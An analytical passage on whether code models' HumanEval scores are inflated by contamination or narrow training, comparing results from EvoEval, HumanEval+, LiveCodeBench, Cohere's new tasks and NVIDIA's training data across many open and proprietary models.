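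The subtle changes are the most useful test of whether a model has memorised answers. One original task asks for the number of vowels in a word, and the altered version counts only lowercase vowels. A model that has memorised the original may write the old answer and fail. The 5.0% drop understates the effect, because Xia and colleagues compared scores on the altered tasks with scores on all 164 originals, and the 100 they altered were easier than average. Compared with the original versions of those 100 tasks, scores fell by 24.0%.

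Instruction-tuned models lost 7.6% on average on the subtle set, and base models lost less than 1%. When tasks were only reworded, the tuned models lost 3.4% with longer descriptions and 4.0% with shorter ones, while the base models improved slightly with both. Xia and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the tuned models had memorised the benchmark.

The models' strength explains part of the difference, though. Weak models have more to gain from an easier set of tasks, and most of the base models are weak. Among models that solved at least half of HumanEval, the four base models lost 9.6% on the subtle set and the 24 tuned ones lost 10.0%, going by the published scores. Tuned and base models differed much only among the weaker models.

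Open models seem to have lost slightly more than proprietary ones. Of the tuned models with original scores above 60, the 15 open ones lost 11% on average and the seven proprietary ones 7%. But the ranges overlap a lot, since Gemini Pro lost 15% and the open XwinCoder-34B only 3%. With 100 tasks, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

### How far the order changes

Rewriting the tasks changed the ranking more than adding tests did. Among the 20 models with the highest HumanEval scores in the EvoEval run, 36 of the 190 pairs changed order when the models were ranked by their average score on the five new sets. Adding tests changed the order of 18 pairs in the leaderboard's top 20.

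Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere had people with programming contest experience write 161 new tasks in HumanEval's style, then scored 28 models on them. Among the top 20 models on HumanEval, 29 pairs change order on the new tasks. Claude-3-Haiku falls from 8th to 14th place, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B-instruct rises from 14th to 10th.

These counts don't measure contamination, because the new tasks are harder and a different sample of tasks would reorder models with similar scores by chance, even if no model had seen HumanEval. Rerunning HumanEval with a different set-up had already reversed the order of 22 of 91 pairs of open models.

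Individual models' ranks changed more on single problem sets. Phind-CodeLlama fell from 13th on HumanEval to 24th of 51 on the difficult tasks, and OpenChat fell from 12th to 38th on the tasks with helper functions. Xia and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning uses mostly self-contained exercises, so models get little practice calling existing functions.

The new tasks also provide a check on some of the swaps in rank that the added tests produced. Each pair in the table starts with the model that moved ahead on HumanEval+. The EvoEval scores are averages over the five new sets.

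| Pair | EvoEval | LiveCodeBench, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4 | 61.4 and 63.0 | 84.4 and 78.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 | 40.6 and 48.4 | 53.4 and 53.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-Python-34B | 40.6 and 36.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct and 7B-instruct-v1.5 | 41.4 and 44.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct and XwinCoder-34B | 41.4 and 43.4 | – |
| phi-2 and DeepSeek-Coder-33B-base | 28.2 and 34.0 | – |

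On EvoEval, the new order holds only for Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder. Gaps of two to four points on 500 tasks may well be due to chance. Xia and colleagues also used January 2024 versions of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5, newer than the versions that had swapped places, and GPT-4 may have had an advantage on tasks it generated. GPT-3.5's lead of almost eight points over Phind-CodeLlama is less likely to be due to chance, though the newer version may account for some of it.

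On LiveCodeBench's easy problems, Phind-CodeLlama ties with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4-Turbo beats GPT-4, as it does on HumanEval+. So the new problems give some support for GPT-4-Turbo's rise but hardly any for the other models' rises, including DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct's on both benchmarks.

### Contamination, difficulty or narrow training

DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct scores higher than Claude-3-Sonnet on HumanEval+ but is 21 points behind it on the easy contest problems. Difficulty can't fully explain this reversal, because harder problems should lower the scores of equally able models by similar amounts.

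Jain and colleagues mention overfitting to HumanEval, but also suggest that the open models' fine-tuning data may be less varied than that of proprietary models. A model trained mostly on short, self-contained exercises would do well on HumanEval without having seen any of its tasks. It would still do poorly on contest problems, which usually have longer descriptions and need less familiar methods.

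The two explanations predict different results on tasks that resemble HumanEval. A model that has memorised the benchmark should lose its advantage as soon as the tasks change, even slightly, whereas a model that has practised on too narrow a range of tasks should lose ground gradually as they become less like HumanEval. The EvoEval run includes two pairs of models with identical scores on the original HumanEval, which allow a rough check.

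| Proprietary and open model | HumanEval | Subtle changes | All five EvoEval sets | Easy contest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct | 74.4 each | 65 and 61 | 47.6 and 41.4 | 63.0 and 46.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) and Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 76.8 each | 70 and 67 | 48.4 and 44.6 | 56.8 and 49.2 |

In both pairs, the open model is only three or four points behind when the problems are subtly changed, but it falls further behind on the contest problems. This pattern fits narrow training better than memorised answers, unless the proprietary models had memorised just as much. But two pairs are very little evidence. In a third pair, Claude 2.1 and CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, the open model does slightly better on EvoEval, and its contest score of 7.8 is suspiciously low.

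Cohere's new tasks also suggest that memorised answers did not inflate DeepSeek-Coder-33B-instruct's HumanEval score much more than those of Claude-3-Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its score drops from 73 on HumanEval to 39 on the new tasks, while Claude-3-Sonnet's drops from 74 to 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 75 to 37. The 28 models that Matton and colleagues tested did not include the smaller DeepSeek models, which have the widest gaps on LiveCodeBench.

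Matton and colleagues also tested the effect of training data directly by adding evol-instruct, a public set of generated exercises of the kind used for WizardCoder, to the training of one of Cohere's models. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on the new tasks stayed the same.

Many exercises in evol-instruct closely resemble HumanEval's. Matton and colleagues can't tell whether copies leaked in or whether there are so few different short exercises to write that a large enough collection covers most of them. Either way, the result is much the same for someone choosing a model, because the higher score didn't carry over to harder tasks of the same type.

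### Newer open models

Later results show the same gap between open models that differ only in their training. Ahmad and colleagues trained existing base models on NVIDIA's five million exercises and compared the results with the makers' own instruction-tuned versions of those models.

| Base model | HumanEval+, maker's version | HumanEval+, NVIDIA's version | LiveCodeBench, maker's version | LiveCodeBench, NVIDIA's version |
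|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 50.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | 65.2 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.1 | 84.1 | 32.3 | 39.7 |

NVIDIA's data raised the two small Llama models' scores by about 20 points on HumanEval+ and almost nothing on LiveCodeBench. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved mostly on LiveCodeBench instead. Ahmad and colleagues removed exercises that shared runs of words with the benchmarks, so exact copies are unlikely to explain the gains, though rephrased ones could have remained. They suggest that many LiveCodeBench problems are too hard for models as small as the two Llamas. They also generated part of the training data from about 25,000 contest questions, which may have helped the Qwen model.

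*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* includes a similar comparison from 2026. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-9B score almost the same on HumanEval+ (82.8 and 82.2) and MBPP+ (66.0 and 65.8), but they score 22.3 and 39.2 on 175 LiveCodeBench contest problems from early 2025. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct scores 72.2 on HumanEval+ and 14.3 on the same contest problems.

The augmented benchmarks therefore do not show the 17-point difference between the two Qwen models. Some of that difference may come from contamination, since the problems are newer than Qwen2.5-Coder but probably older than Qwen3.5. Neither study tested a proprietary model, so neither shows whether proprietary models still do better on new problems than open models with the same HumanEval+ score.
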